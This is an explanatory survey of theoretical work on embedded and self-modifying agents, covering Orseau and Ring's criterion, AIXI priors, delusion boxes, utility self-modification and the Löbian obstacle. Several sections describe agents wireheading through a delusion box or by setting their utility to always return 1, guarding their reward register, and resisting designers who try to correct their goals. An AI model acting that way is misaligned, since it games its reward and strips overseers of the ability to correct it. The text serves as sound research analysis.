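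The first is the indifference prior, which works on an agent that only cares about a fixed number of steps. It uses an altered reference computer that requires every program to begin with a string of extra bits, roughly one per step. Where the string has a 1, the computer flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. Suppose an environment lasts one step and gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. The altered computer gives equal weight to a version of this environment that flips the action and one that does not, so both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The same happens in every other environment and at every other step, so all policies are equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The theorem no longer holds if the agent starts to care about later steps, because there are no extra bits for them.

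The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy chosen in advance, as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero. For example, the prior could give 99% of its weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy ends all future reward. Departing is then worth at most 0.01, so AIXI keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. The third example, the Gödel prior, applies to AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time. This prior prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

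In all the cases that concern AIXI itself, it is still the best agent by its own prior. So its optimality also depends on someone's choice of prior, and Orseau and Ring's criterion is less unusual in this respect than its critics suggest. The bad priors are contrived, and nobody is likely to pick one by accident. But they show that a preference for simple worlds doesn't determine what an agent should do until someone also decides how to measure simplicity.

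*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that better exploration can reduce the problem for AIXI. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. Exploring is riskier for an embedded agent because a bad experiment can destroy the program that would have learned from it.

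### Wyeth's three tests

Wyeth has proposed three tests of whether a theory of intelligence is useful and applied them to a range of theories, including Orseau and Ring's.

Wyeth's first test is whether a theory's definitions are robust, meaning that its conclusions do not depend on arbitrary details. For example, changing the number of symbols on a Turing machine's tape does not change which functions Turing machines can compute. His second test, self-optimisation, is whether an agent could learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Bayesian probability theory does well on this test because people who start with different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. The last test is whether the theory has a continuous relaxation, a version that a computer can improve through many small adjustments. Modern machine learning works almost entirely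 this way, and he suspects that searching through separate, unrelated designs is intractable for real-world problems.

Wyeth thinks Solomonoff's predictor passes all three. He regards training language models to predict the next piece of a text as a continuous version of it. AIXI does somewhat worse, partly because a bad enough reference computer can ruin it. Wyeth suspects that supplying a long record of past interactions in advance could overcome this.

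Wyeth thinks Orseau and Ring's criterion does poorly on every test. He sees no reason for the best program to stay the same when the model of computation changes, and he expects the best agent for the Game of Life to look completely different from those for other worlds. He also expects no learning guarantee, because the program with the best average score may not work in our universe at all. The closest practical approximation is an evolutionary algorithm that tests programs in a physics simulator and keeps the successful ones. But a simulator never matches the real world exactly, Wyeth knows of no good continuous version, and such methods have fallen well behind the leading ones. As far as he can tell, theories like Orseau and Ring's have not led to any algorithms. He expects the criterion to be useful mainly as a concept, an extreme case that designers know is too idealised to aim for.

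Wyeth's first verdict combines dependence on arbitrary details with dependence on facts about the world. Translating "build, then work" into another programming language changes its bits, but it can still be the best program if the length limit leaves room for the translation. "Work" ranked above it in the safer workshop because of a fact about the world, and a theory of what to build should depend on such facts. Arbitrary details do matter when ρ is a universal distribution, because the choice of reference computer then affects the ranking. So Wyeth's criticism applies mainly to designers who know too little to put anything more specific into ρ.

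His other two verdicts seem right. The diagonal argument shows that no guarantee can cover every environment that can read the agent's code, and the bound above gives no guarantee to a designer whose beliefs are widely spread. Even a one-bit adjustment can make a working program useless, so the scores of similar programs are a poor guide to where the best one lies.

### A mail sorter with a provably optimal program

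Wyeth extends his doubt about learning guarantees to bounded optimality, because the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. But Russell and Subramanian derived optimal programs for one kind of machine. Their example is an automated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and has to send it to a bin before the next letter arrives.

The sorter has several recognition routines. Each has a run time and a quality, which is its probability of choosing the right bin. A program is a fixed sequence of routines. When the next letter arrives, the sorter follows the recommendation of the best routine that has finished.

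If the time of the next arrival is known, the best program is the single most accurate routine that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the score by a fixed amount c, the best program is again a single routine, the one with the highest value of quality minus c times run time.

Now suppose the deadline is random, equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, and there are three routines with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of two, five and seven seconds. If the machine runs the first routine and then the second, it uses the first answer when the deadline falls between two and seven seconds, and the second answer when it falls later. This program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.25. The most accurate routine alone scores only 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish in time. No sequence scores more than 0.25, but running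 the second routine alone scores the same.

With more routines, checking every sequence soon becomes impractical. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence runs its routines in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2ⁿ sequences to consider for n routines. They also give a procedure that finds the best one in a number of steps roughly proportional to n²L, where L is the total run time of all the routines. For forty routines that take one, two, three and so on up to forty seconds, there are about a trillion ordered sequences, while n²L is about 1.3 million.

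A simulation tested the result with forty neural networks, in which a network that ran for time t had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The machine could also reject a letter at once. The machine performed best at about six letters per minute, where the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, without any extra computing power. At that rate, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer letters, since a quick network had usually produced an answer even when a slower one had not finished. The optimal sequence also coped better when the time between letters varied more.

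The designer does not need perfect information about the routines. Suppose a learning algorithm produces each routine with a quality within ε of the best possible for its run time, and the designer's estimates of these qualities are accurate to within δ. The program the designer builds from these routines, using the estimates, then falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

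Russell and Subramanian also partly answer the complaint about different computers. They define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in environments above a certain level of complexity, it does at least as well on a machine that is faster by some constant factor as any rival does on the original machine. A single program can meet this standard for every pattern of deadlines by running the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. In the example with three routines, on a machine four times as fast, this program has the most accurate routine's answer after 2.75 seconds. It scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the optimal program on the original machine.

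These proofs depend on a very simple setting, in which earlier decisions do not affect later letters and nothing can erase or alter the sorter's program. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their agents are very simple and expect strict optimality to be difficult to achieve among a wider range of programs. The workshop calculation applies the same approach to an embedded agent on a tiny scale. It suggests that Orseau and Ring's criterion can guide a designer who has already narrowed down the programs and the possible worlds, though that narrowing may be much of the design work.

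### Interactivity as a measurable standard

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity that an embedded agent can try to increase without a designer's ρ or u. They call it interactivity. An agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is again the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. In the second term, the program may use the agent's past behaviour. The environment serves as the reference computer, so nobody has to pick one.

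An agent's interactivity is high if its future is complicated to describe from scratch but easy to describe given its past. An agent that always outputs 0 in an unchanging environment has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple to describe. An agent that tosses coins also has very little, because its past doesn't help describe its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity, however large the agent is.

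They also propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, a claim they describe as speculative. One reason to doubt it is that an agent can score well without adapting. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them repeatedly. Describing its next 1,000 outputs takes about 1,000 bits from scratch but very few given its past, so its interactivity is close to 1,000 bits even though it never adapts.

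Interactivity is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate it from prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The estimate is the difference between the errors of a frozen copy of this predictor and those of a copy that keeps learning. This handles the repeating agent better than the exact definition, because once the predictor has learned the loop, further learning makes no difference and the estimate falls to zero. To keep the estimate high, an agent has to keep doing things it cannot predict yet but can soon learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an agent pursuing this goal ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

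In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Its predictor was linear, and its actions came from a deep neural network with either linear units or ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative). The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a wave that slowly changed shape, so a fixed predictor could follow it only for a short time. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

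Unlike Orseau and Ring's criterion, this standard comes with a method for training agents through small adjustments, so it does better on Wyeth's third test. But it replaces the designer's goal with a different one. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward. Their experiments do not test this, and nothing in the experiments can damage the agent. In the safer version of the workshop, "work" is the best of the four programs, yet it would probably have very low interactivity because it does the same thing at every step.

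## What the criterion implies for self-modification

The designer's influence ends when the initial program starts running, but the program may rewrite itself many times after that. Orseau and Ring's criterion has no rule about which rewrites to allow, because it already scores everything that follows from the initial program, including its rewrites.

### A rewrite as one more event

Under ρ, an agent rewriting its own code is much like an agent building a shield. Both actions take time, may go wrong, and change what the world contains. A rewrite is good if it raises the expected total of the original u. Orseau and Ring say their self-modifying bounded agent ranks first partly by "choosing good future policies for itself".

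Suppose a program in the more dangerous workshop can rewrite itself into a sturdier version, which accidents erase with probability 0.05 per step instead of 0.2. Like building a shield, the rewrite takes one unprotected step without output. If the rewrite always succeeds, the program's value is 0.497. If a quarter of rewrites fail and leave code that does nothing, the value falls to 0.372, still above the 0.357 for "work". The rewrite stops being worthwhile when it fails more than about 28% of the time.

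### What the best program need not contain

By definition, no other program within the length limit leads to a better future on average than the best one. In that sense, the best program has good successors, but only in expectation, since a quarter of the rewrites above end in a useless program. The criterion does not imply that the best program must contain u or protect its own goals from change.

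In a hypothetical workshop without accidents, the only useful work is sanding boards for the first ten steps and painting them after that. The program "sand, then paint" contains no statement of the designer's utility function, u. Its only goal at first is to sand as many boards as possible, but after ten steps it replaces itself with a program whose goal is to paint them. It always does the useful job, so it scores 1. "Keep sanding" protects its original goal and scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.651. "Consult u" contains a full statement of u and spends a tenth of every step working out which job counts, so it scores 0.9. It also needs more bits and may not fit within the length limit.

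This works because the designer knows when the job will change. If the change is equally likely to come after five or twenty steps, no fixed schedule scores more than about 0.766, while "consult u" still scores 0.9. So, depending on ρ, a program that represents u can do better when the designer cannot foresee what u will require.

### The simpleton offer

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), by the same researchers, starts from agents that do have a built-in utility function. Orseau and Ring modelled these agents closely on AIXI, let them modify their own code, and let the environment read that code but not write it. They wanted to know whether the agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. They tested this with the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in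 any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action.

The study compared four types of agent, which Ring and Orseau define in a companion paper. A reinforcement-learning agent values the rewards it will receive over a fixed number of steps. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves its value. A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future step, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

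According to LessWrong, a utility-maximising agent accepts the gambit because it offers the highest possible utility. This is clearest for the reinforcement-learning agent, which is offered the rewards it values. The definitions suggest how the other types would respond. The goal seeker should accept if the deal immediately gives it the observations that count as success. The prediction seeker should accept a lifetime of perfectly predictable signals, provided that its correct predictions still count after the change. The knowledge seeker is harder to persuade, because it learns nothing from predictable signals and a simpleton cannot carry out experiments. It should accept only if it would learn more as a passive simpleton than it could as an active agent.

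An agent that accepts a false offer cannot recover, because it can no longer act. Suppose refusing is worth 0.6 per step, accepting a genuine offer is worth 1, and accepting a false one is worth 0. The agent should accept if it is more than 60% sure that the offer is genuine. If agents are 70% sure and well calibrated, they all accept, and three in ten of them get 0 per step from then on.

Under the criterion, u determines whether accepting the offer is a mistake. If u is the reward received, accepting a genuine offer is right. If u is the work done in a workshop, an idle simpleton scores 0, however much reward it receives. But if the environment has another machine do all the work in return, accepting is the best choice for the designer too.

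### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau next considered agents that can produce their own rewards. They placed a device called a delusion box between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent's own code stays fixed, so the box can alter only what the agent observes.

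The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a constant reward of 1. Suppose it would otherwise earn an average reward of r̄, and it believes with probability P that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. It therefore starts using the box at the latest when

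P > 1/(2 − r̄)

which is about 67% if it normally earns 0.5 and about 91% if it normally earns 0.9.

The goal seeker can choose to use the box on much weaker evidence. If three faked observations would satisfy its goal but actually achieving it takes ten steps, faking is worth P × 2⁻³ and actually achieving it is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

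The prediction seeker has an incentive to use a delusion box because learning that the box exists can take far fewer errors than learning the whole environment. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so an environment with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ may take about 1,000 errors to learn. If all the environments with a delusion box have a combined probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about ten errors are enough to learn that a box exists. The agent then uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence and avoids the remaining errors.

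The knowledge seeker has the opposite incentive. If it watches signals of its own making, it can learn at most that it has a box. To find out which of the environments with a box it is in, it has to study the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not consistently use the box. Their argument concerns an agent that already knows its environment and acts to maximise what a learner would find out, but they expect a real learner to behave similarly.

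Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, but point out that the agent can still think clearly and receive information about the world, since it only has to replace the reward. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving that information.

This difference matters once the environment can overwrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the environment can turn the reinforcement-learning agent into a simpleton that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so it behaves just like the survival agent, and it can still watch for danger. A prediction seeker also needs its code to stay intact, but watching for danger means letting in observations that it may fail to predict. A goal seeker might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats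 or negotiating, then use the box. If reaching its goal in the real world is dangerous, it might use the box anyway. The knowledge seeker also has to survive, but survival alone gives it no knowledge, so it does not become a survival agent.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence. This is a strange recommendation for anyone who wants something other than knowledge, since a knowledge seeker in a workshop would run experiments instead of sanding boards. The agent resists the box because its utility depends on learning about the world behind the box. A designer could also make utility depend directly on that world.

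Under Orseau and Ring's later criterion, the utility function u can count finished boards, so a program that shows itself pictures of finished boards gets no credit for them. But a designer can also choose a u equal to the number stored in a reward register. The best initial program would then fill the register and guard it.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent might also replace its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function always return 1. After that, it only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

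In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would not change its own goal, because that goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. Everitt and colleagues wanted to find out when that argument holds. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. They assume the agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates what a real agent could do.

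Let u be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy. An action a installs a utility function u′ and a policy π′, either of which may be the same as before. If the agent changes its utility function, π′ is the policy that is best for the new one. With h as the history and e as the next percept, the value of the action can take three forms:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(hae) + γ·V(π, hae)]

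Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ·V(π, hae)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ·V(π′, hae)]

V repeats the same calculation from the next step on. The hedonistic calculation scores each future step with the utility function the agent will have at that step, while the ignorant and realistic calculations use u throughout. The ignorant calculation assumes that the present policy will keep choosing the actions even if the agent replaces it, while the realistic one uses the policy that will actually choose them.

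Suppose in the chess game good play earns an average utility of 0.5 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The agent is about to make a good move and can either keep its utility function or install the one that always returns 1. An agent with the new function has no reason to play carefully, so suppose it plays carelessly from then on.

| Value function | Keep the utility function | Install "always 1" |
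|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each row. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the utility function "always 1" is an optimal policy, because no utility function allows a higher total. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

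The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function depend only on moves and percepts, and not on which modifications it has made. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every later step, whatever percepts have arrived, the policy then in use picks an action that is just as good by the original utility function as the one π₁ would have picked:

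Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The subscript on Q₁ means that the calculation uses the agent's original utility function. The proof goes step by step, assuming at each step that the agent has acted optimally so far. If a new policy would act worse than π₁ after some possible percept, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping π₁, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. An agent that acts optimally will therefore not install it.

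Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is essentially safe with respect to self-modification. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone, which is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that produces the same behaviour with less computation. It also covers only histories that the agent's own actions can produce, so a later policy might contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

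Safe here means faithful to the original utility function, even if that function is wrong. A realistic agent whose original goal was sanding would refuse to become a painter, and would score 0.651 in the workshop where "sand, then paint" scores 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would resist designers who tried to correct its goal. If its utility function was supposed to change as it learned what people value, it would want to modify itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues also expect it to remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility. Kim and Lee's agents, which occasionally act at random, would have a reason to delete that randomness if they evaluated self-modifications in this way.

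The theorem does not rule out the delusion box either. A realistic chess agent will not change its utility function, but if that function only reads the latest reward, the agent may still alter the chess program to send high rewards even when the agent has not won.

The realistic value function resembles Orseau and Ring's criterion, since both judge a successor by what it will actually do, using a fixed utility function. But Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires an initial policy that is exactly optimal, with no limits on length or computing time, and an environment that does not react to the agent's code. Suppose a trading partner can read the agent's code and will trade only after the agent has rewritten itself so that it must deliver the goods. The rewrite may be worth making even though, when the time comes to deliver, keeping the goods would yield more utility. Orseau and Ring's criterion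 can account for the benefit of such a rewrite, whereas the theorem's assumptions exclude this case.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, rewrites its own software when it finds a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. Its initial software has two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs by testing pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and a proof, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known of the environment, and the utility function. A rewrite may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.

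If the machine leaves its software unchanged, it continues the search, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting for anything the search might find later. A small improvement that would block a larger one fails this test if the search is likely enough to find the larger one soon. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial way of searching.

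The machine can prove that a rewrite is worthwhile without being certain it will succeed, for example when its axioms imply that the sturdier version in the workshop fails a quarter of the time. But if the search for a proof takes two steps, during which the machine has no output or protection, and the rewrite then always succeeds, the machine scores 0.257, the same as "search, build, then work". A program that makes the same rewrite without a proof scores 0.497. It ranks higher because the criterion gives no extra credit for having a proof.

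The Gödel machine also ignores every improvement that it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who thinks people cannot do much about a rewrite either if no proof of its usefulness exists. His view seems hasty, because engineers often adopt changes that worked in tests without being able to prove they are improvements. Fallenstein and Soares study agents that need a proof before they approve a successor. This requirement runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a consistent proof system can prove about its own reliability.

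A proof of benefit is also only as good as the utility function it refers to. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of future rewards, and the machine receives those rewards as inputs. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box. With this utility function, a rewrite that uses the box could be proved beneficial.

Orseau and Ring raise a different objection, that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control how their actions affect the hardware that runs them. In Schmidhuber's design, the hardware axioms describe a fixed rule for how the machine's internal state changes from one cycle to the next. The machine can therefore reason about any change to its software, but it assumes its processor will keep following that rule. If a technician installs a faster chip, or radiation flips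 bits in memory, the axioms no longer describe the machine, and its proofs no longer guarantee anything.

Orseau and Ring mention a partial remedy for software changes. Outsiders could submit new source code, perhaps with a proof that it is better, and the machine could adopt it after checking the proof. They consider this a restricted form of external modification, since an environment that can write to memory can change the code without the machine's approval. A designer could try to extend the axioms to cover the chip, the technician and the radiation, but would then need much the same knowledge that their criterion requires for ρ.

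## Can an agent that uses the criterion trust its successors?

Fallenstein and Soares apply Orseau and Ring's criterion to an agent that chooses its own next version. Unlike AIXI, such an agent cannot assume that its later choices will be good, so it needs a reason to believe that its successor will behave well.

The successor also reasons, perhaps better than the agent does. In many results in logic, a system that reasons about itself either runs into contradiction or fails to prove something obvious. Fallenstein and Soares show that a self-modifying agent can go wrong in both ways, depending on its assumptions. It may approve plainly bad decisions or be unable to approve plainly safe rewrites of itself.

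### A suggester, a verifier and a fallback

Their model agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. The action includes both what the agent does in the world and the internal state it ends up in, so leaving its code unchanged is one possible action among others. A function EU(o, a), between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. This function contains nearly everything the agent believes about its environment, so it replaces both ρ and u. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate it.

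A fallback policy gives the agent a default action for each observation, which might be to do nothing. The agent also has a suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action a, together with a formal proof, in some theory T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise it takes the fallback action. T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

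Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI system that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. A harmless fallback policy makes the agent almost certainly not destructive, and a good suggester may make it beneficial.

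They admit that formal proof is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which an agent has to examine when it considers a new version of itself.

### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the suggester proposes installing a new version of the agent with a faster suggester. The new version has the same design, with its own fallback policy and a verifier that accepts proofs in a theory T′. The old verifier approves the installation only if it receives a proof in T that installing the new version is at least as good as taking the old fallback action.

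In a workshop, for example, the new version might receive a delivery of oak with probability 0.6 or pine with probability 0.3. With probability 0.1, an accident stops it from working as an agent, and the future is worth 0.2. If the new version takes its own fallback action, the future is worth 0.7 after oak and 0.5 after pine. The average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.59. If the old fallback action is worth 0.55, installing the new version is better even if its suggester never finds anything. Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove this about the environment.

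But the new version will sometimes follow its suggester instead. The proof therefore also has to show that the new version always does at least as well as its own fallback policy. The natural argument is the one that justified the original agent:

1. The new version's source code shows that it either takes its fallback action or has found a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good.
2. If T′ proves that the chosen action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
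3. So the new version does at least as well as its fallback policy after every observation, and installing it is worth at least 0.59.

T can prove the first step by inspecting the code, and the third follows from the other two. The second is an instance of a general premise about T′, which covers every statement φ:

if T′ proves φ, then φ is true

A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. The agent needs to prove in T that T′ is sound, at least for statements about which actions are better.

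### Why no consistent theory can prove its own soundness

Löb's theorem (1955) rules out the simplest choice, in which the new version keeps the old theory, so that T′ = T. The theorem applies to any theory T that has standard rules of proof and can express enough arithmetic. If such a theory proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then it already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, the enlarged theory is consistent, because any contradiction derived from "φ is false" would give a proof of φ in T. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that T proves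 φ.

If T proves the soundness premise about itself for every φ, it proves every φ, including 0 = 1. It also proves that burning down the workshop is at least as good as doing nothing, so the verifier would approve burning it down.

If both versions use ZFC, this disaster does not happen, because ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove its own soundness. But the argument for the new version stops at the second step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still approve a successor if it can work out and check every one of the successor's actions in advance, but it cannot do so by arguing in general that the successor's design is trustworthy, even if the only change is a faster suggester. The Gödel machine has the same problem. Its fallback is to keep running as a Gödel machine, and it also cannot rule out that an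 undetected inconsistency would lead this fallback to the best policy by luck. It therefore cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better.

A real verifier only reads proofs up to some length k, and showing that these short proofs are reliable might be easier than showing that all proofs are. For one fixed k and one statement, a theory can show this by checking every possible proof, but if proofs are 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check. A single argument that works for all large k is limited by a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states, following work by Andrew Critch. Suppose a theory proves that, for every k above some threshold, a statement φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every k above some possibly higher threshold.

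The same theorem helps programs cooperate. DupocBot cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate. This satisfies the condition of the bounded theorem, so for large enough k the proof exists and both copies cooperate. DupocBot is designed so that proving it will cooperate makes it cooperate, but proving that a new program will do good work in the workshop does not make the program do so.

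Rice's theorem limits self-improvement in a different way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, by this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible change to a program whether the change is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses related self-referential constructions to study agents that must verify a change before making it. The limit from Rice's theorem matters less to the suggester-verifier agent, which can reject a proposed change if it cannot tell whether the change is an improvement. The Löbian obstacle is more troubling because it affects one of the easiest cases, a successor almost identical to the agent.

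### The button that is never pressed

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust by describing an agent that wants somebody to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Its fallback action is to press.

Suppose the agent accepts the soundness premise about its own theory. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is at least as good as pressing. Because it trusts its proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting is therefore as good as pressing, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

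This is called the procrastination paradox, after the person who always plans to start work tomorrow. Each decision to wait relies on the next decision being sound, but the button never gets pressed. An outside observer can see that a program that always waits scores 0 and one that presses scores 1. The agent makes the mistake only when it judges its successor by relying on the successor's own reasoning.

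Discounting removes this example. If a press is worth only 0.9 times as much one step later, waiting is worth at most 0.9, and the agent can see that this is less than the 1 it gets by pressing now. But a theory that proves its own soundness is still inconsistent, so it also proves that waiting is better.

The paradox does not depend on the details of formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein found that it was subject to almost the same paradox.

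An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button, because it cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". This makes the obstacle harder to remove, since an agent must trust its successors enough to approve a safe rewrite but not so much that it puts off its task forever.

### A descending chain and an ascending one

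The simplest way around Löb's theorem is for each version of the agent to use a weaker theory than the version before it. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be ZFC with added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. These theories are all consistent if it is consistent to add to ZFC the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is a very large infinite set that mathematicians often assume exists to prove that ZFC is consistent.

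An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can no longer approve successors in this way. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ reaches the same point after a thousand rewrites. An agent that uses T₇ also cannot use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself, because the copy would use T₇ too.

Fallenstein had found a more promising approach in 2013, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory Tₙ proves that the next one, Tₙ₊₁, is reliable for a restricted class of statements. The index now goes up, so an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because no theory in the sequence proves its own reliability.

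The permitted statements have the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any given ℓ. In a computable environment, "for every ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world by time ℓ" has this form, and if it is false, a long enough calculation will show that. "The button will be pressed at some time" does not obviously have this form, since no finite wait can show that the button will never be pressed. The restriction therefore seems to exclude the kind of promise that led to procrastination.

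It is less obvious that a comparison of expected utilities has the right form. Discounted utility is an infinite sum, and a program can only add up finitely many terms. Fallenstein and Soares solve this by replacing the inequality between the two totals with an equivalent statement about every pair of times t and t′:

(new version's discounted utility up to t) + (all weights after t) ≥ (fallback's discounted utility up to t′)

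The weights after t add up to the most that the new version could still gain, since no step has a utility above 1. A computer can check the inequality for each pair of times. Suppose step n has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1), as in the workshop, and the new version gains a utility of 0.5 per step while the fallback gains 0.6. After 23 steps, the new version can reach at most about 0.544, even with a utility of 1 at every later step. The fallback already has about 0.547, so the claim that the new version is at least as good is false.

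Fallenstein and Soares report that an agent with the infinite sequence of theories can use this form to justify successors much as in the original argument, but they omit the full details. The method requires the weights and utilities to be rational and computable, and the weights to have a rational sum. If ρ is a universal distribution, which Orseau and Ring suggest as a starting point, expected utilities are uncomputable and the method does not apply. An agent with a simpler, computable ρ could use it. Fallenstein and Soares still regard the search for a fully satisfying solution as open.

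*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) continues the work on proof-based agents by considering a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program cannot prove its own safety, but a small change to its design restores its trust in itself.

### Trusting later beliefs

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the broader task of reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that may be far more intelligent than the agent itself. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict what a superhuman mind would do. If an agent could predict its successor's every move, it would have little need for the successor's extra intelligence. It therefore has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as what it is trying to achieve and how it reasons.

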